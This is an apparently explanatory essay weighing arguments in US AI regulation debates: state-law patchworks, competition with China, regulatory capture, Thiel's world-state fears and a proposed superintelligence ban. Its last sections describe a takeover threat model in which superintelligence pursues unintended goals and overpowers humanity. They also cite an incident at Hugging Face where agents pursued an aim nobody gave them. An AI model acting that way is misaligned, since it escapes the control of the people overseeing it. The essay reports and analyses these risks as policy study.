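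Even if a patchwork of state AI laws is as bad as predicted, that is only a reason for uniformity, which could mean strict rules, mild rules or none. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a patchwork is costly and self-defeating, and fairly concludes that a federal law could help if it replaced the state laws. Someone who wants Congress to cancel the state laws and put nothing in their place also needs to argue that having no rule is better than having one.

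The best evidence of whether the patchwork of state laws is harmful would be the cost of complying with each law after the first. The patchwork is doing significant harm if companies start withholding models from particular states or hire separate staff for each one, but not if a company that complies with California's law spends almost nothing more to comply with New York's.

### Losing the lead to China

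Opponents of SB 1047 said that it would undermine American competitiveness, and Thierer told Congress that the country had to "win the computational revolution". The full argument is that rules slow American companies, Chinese companies keep their pace and overtake them, and the Chinese government then gains a dangerous military or economic advantage. This argument is hard to assess for rules in general, mostly because the size of the delay depends on the rule.

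In an example with invented numbers, an American company produces a new generation of models every six months, and a Chinese rival works at the same pace but is one generation behind. If a reporting law adds a week to each of the company's generations, the rival needs more than 13 years to catch up. If a rule instead makes the company wait 60 to 90 days before each generation may help build the next, and the company can do nothing useful during the wait, the rival catches up in a year and a half to two years. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a wait of about that length in November 2026. So an argument that is weak against a reporting law such as SB 53 could be strong against his plan, although a real company would continue other research during the wait.

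The example also assumes that the rival never slows down, which is its weakest assumption. If Chinese companies advance partly by learning from American models, they will slow down when American companies do. China might also agree to slow down. A Carnegie Endowment article by Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang reports that the Chinese government has pushed back against the idea, but that Chinese technology and policy circles have reacted with skepticism rather than outright rejection, much as Americans have. How fast China would advance anyway also matters, and that depends on its supply of advanced chips and engineers, whatever California does.

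A rule can even help the United States keep its lead over China. SB 1047 would have required developers to protect their models from theft, including by sophisticated and well-funded attackers, which would include foreign intelligence services. Stealing a model is a quick way to catch up, as China does in the scenario *AI 2027*. To test the prediction that regulation would help China catch up, people could measure how many months separate the best American and Chinese models on the same tasks, and see whether the gap shrinks faster after a rule takes effect than it did before.

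### Whether Amodei's plan is regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets its regulators to serve its interests instead of the public's. Critics have made this charge against Amodei, who in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) asked Congress for a law regulating the most advanced AI companies, including his own. The law would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, let the government block risky training, and impose the wait described above. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

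The charge also comes from people who want regulation. When Amodei published the first part of his argument in September, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with him that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called Trump foolish for saying no regulation was needed and also warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

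This objection combines a claim about motive with a prediction. The motive is a reason to read the plan carefully, but it doesn't show that the plan would have bad effects, since a self-interested person can propose a good law. The prediction is that the law would protect today's leading companies from competition, and its weakest assumption is that the rules would burden rivals more than they burden Anthropic. They might, because if every company has to wait after each big advance, the company in front tends to stay in front, and a large company can pay for evaluators more easily than a smaller one that has just reached the frontier. But the rules would apply first to whoever has the most powerful model.

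The history of SB 1047 suggests that capture might also take the form of a company weakening a rule. Anthropic asked for an amendment that stopped the attorney general from suing over careless safety practices until harm was imminent or had already happened. Legislators agreed, and Brookings thinks the change greatly reduced the bill's power to protect the public. A critic worried about capture should therefore examine whom the November plan would shut out, who would choose and pay the outside testers, and which provisions disappear as the plan moves through Congress.

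A few very rich companies already dominate the industry because training an advanced model costs so much, so concentration would count against the plan only if the plan increased it. Evidence of an increase would include new companies giving up on advanced models because of the rules, or evaluators delaying Anthropic's competitors more often than Anthropic.

### A world state and human extinction

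Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the software company Palantir, brought the Antichrist into the dispute over AI in four private lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025. The Washington Post and the Guardian obtained recordings and reported on the lectures in October. Thiel feared that someone would take power over the whole world by promising to save people from technological disaster. He said the Antichrist of this century would be a person who wants to stop science, and he mentioned the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky as examples of the type.

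That same month, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform all humans at essentially every mental task. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another Turing Award winner, signed it. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be built safely and strong public support for building it. The statement lists human extinction as one of several dangers, while Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their 2025 book that extinction is the expected result of building superintelligence.

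Each side warns that the other's policy leads to an irreversible disaster. People therefore have to compare how well each side links the policy to the disaster, as they would when both teams in a debate predict a nuclear war.

Thiel predicts a chain of four events: people come to fear AI enough to demand action, governments conclude that only worldwide control will work, they create an authority strong enough to enforce it everywhere, and the authority becomes a tyranny that nobody can escape. The third link is the weakest. People have feared nuclear war since 1945, and governments responded with treaties and an inspection agency. Several countries built nuclear weapons anyway, and no world state appeared. Still, part of the argument is plausible. A worldwide ban would require somebody to monitor advanced chips in every country and somebody to deal with governments that refused. Yudkowsky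 wrote in Time in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike.

The baseline weakens Thiel's case, because AI could help a tyrant whether or not anyone regulates it. Software that can watch and analyze everybody would make a police state cheaper to run. Something like the test of opposite disasters also applies, since a treaty might prevent the concentration of power Thiel fears. His forecast could be checked against the terms of an actual treaty, such as whether members can leave and whether the inspectors control any armed force. The religious part of his argument can't be checked this way, so people who don't share the belief have no reason to give it weight.

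Supporters of a ban need two chains of predicted consequences. In the first, companies build superintelligence, it pursues goals that people didn't intend, and it overpowers humanity. The break-in at Hugging Face supports the middle step, because capable agents pursued an aim that nobody had given them. The last step is the weakest, because no AI has ever tried to take over from people who were determined to stop it. The ban must also be judged against the chance of extinction without it, which informed people put anywhere from far below 1 percent to nearly 100 percent.

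People discuss the second chain, from the ban to safety, much less. A ban that only careful countries obey could leave the most dangerous work to secretive ones. Supporters have to explain how inspectors would find a hidden project, and whether they still could once better methods made it possible to train a powerful model on fewer chips. Governments could get some evidence on this before banning anything by agreeing to declare their large computing centers and letting outside inspectors look for one that a cooperating government had deliberately left off the list.
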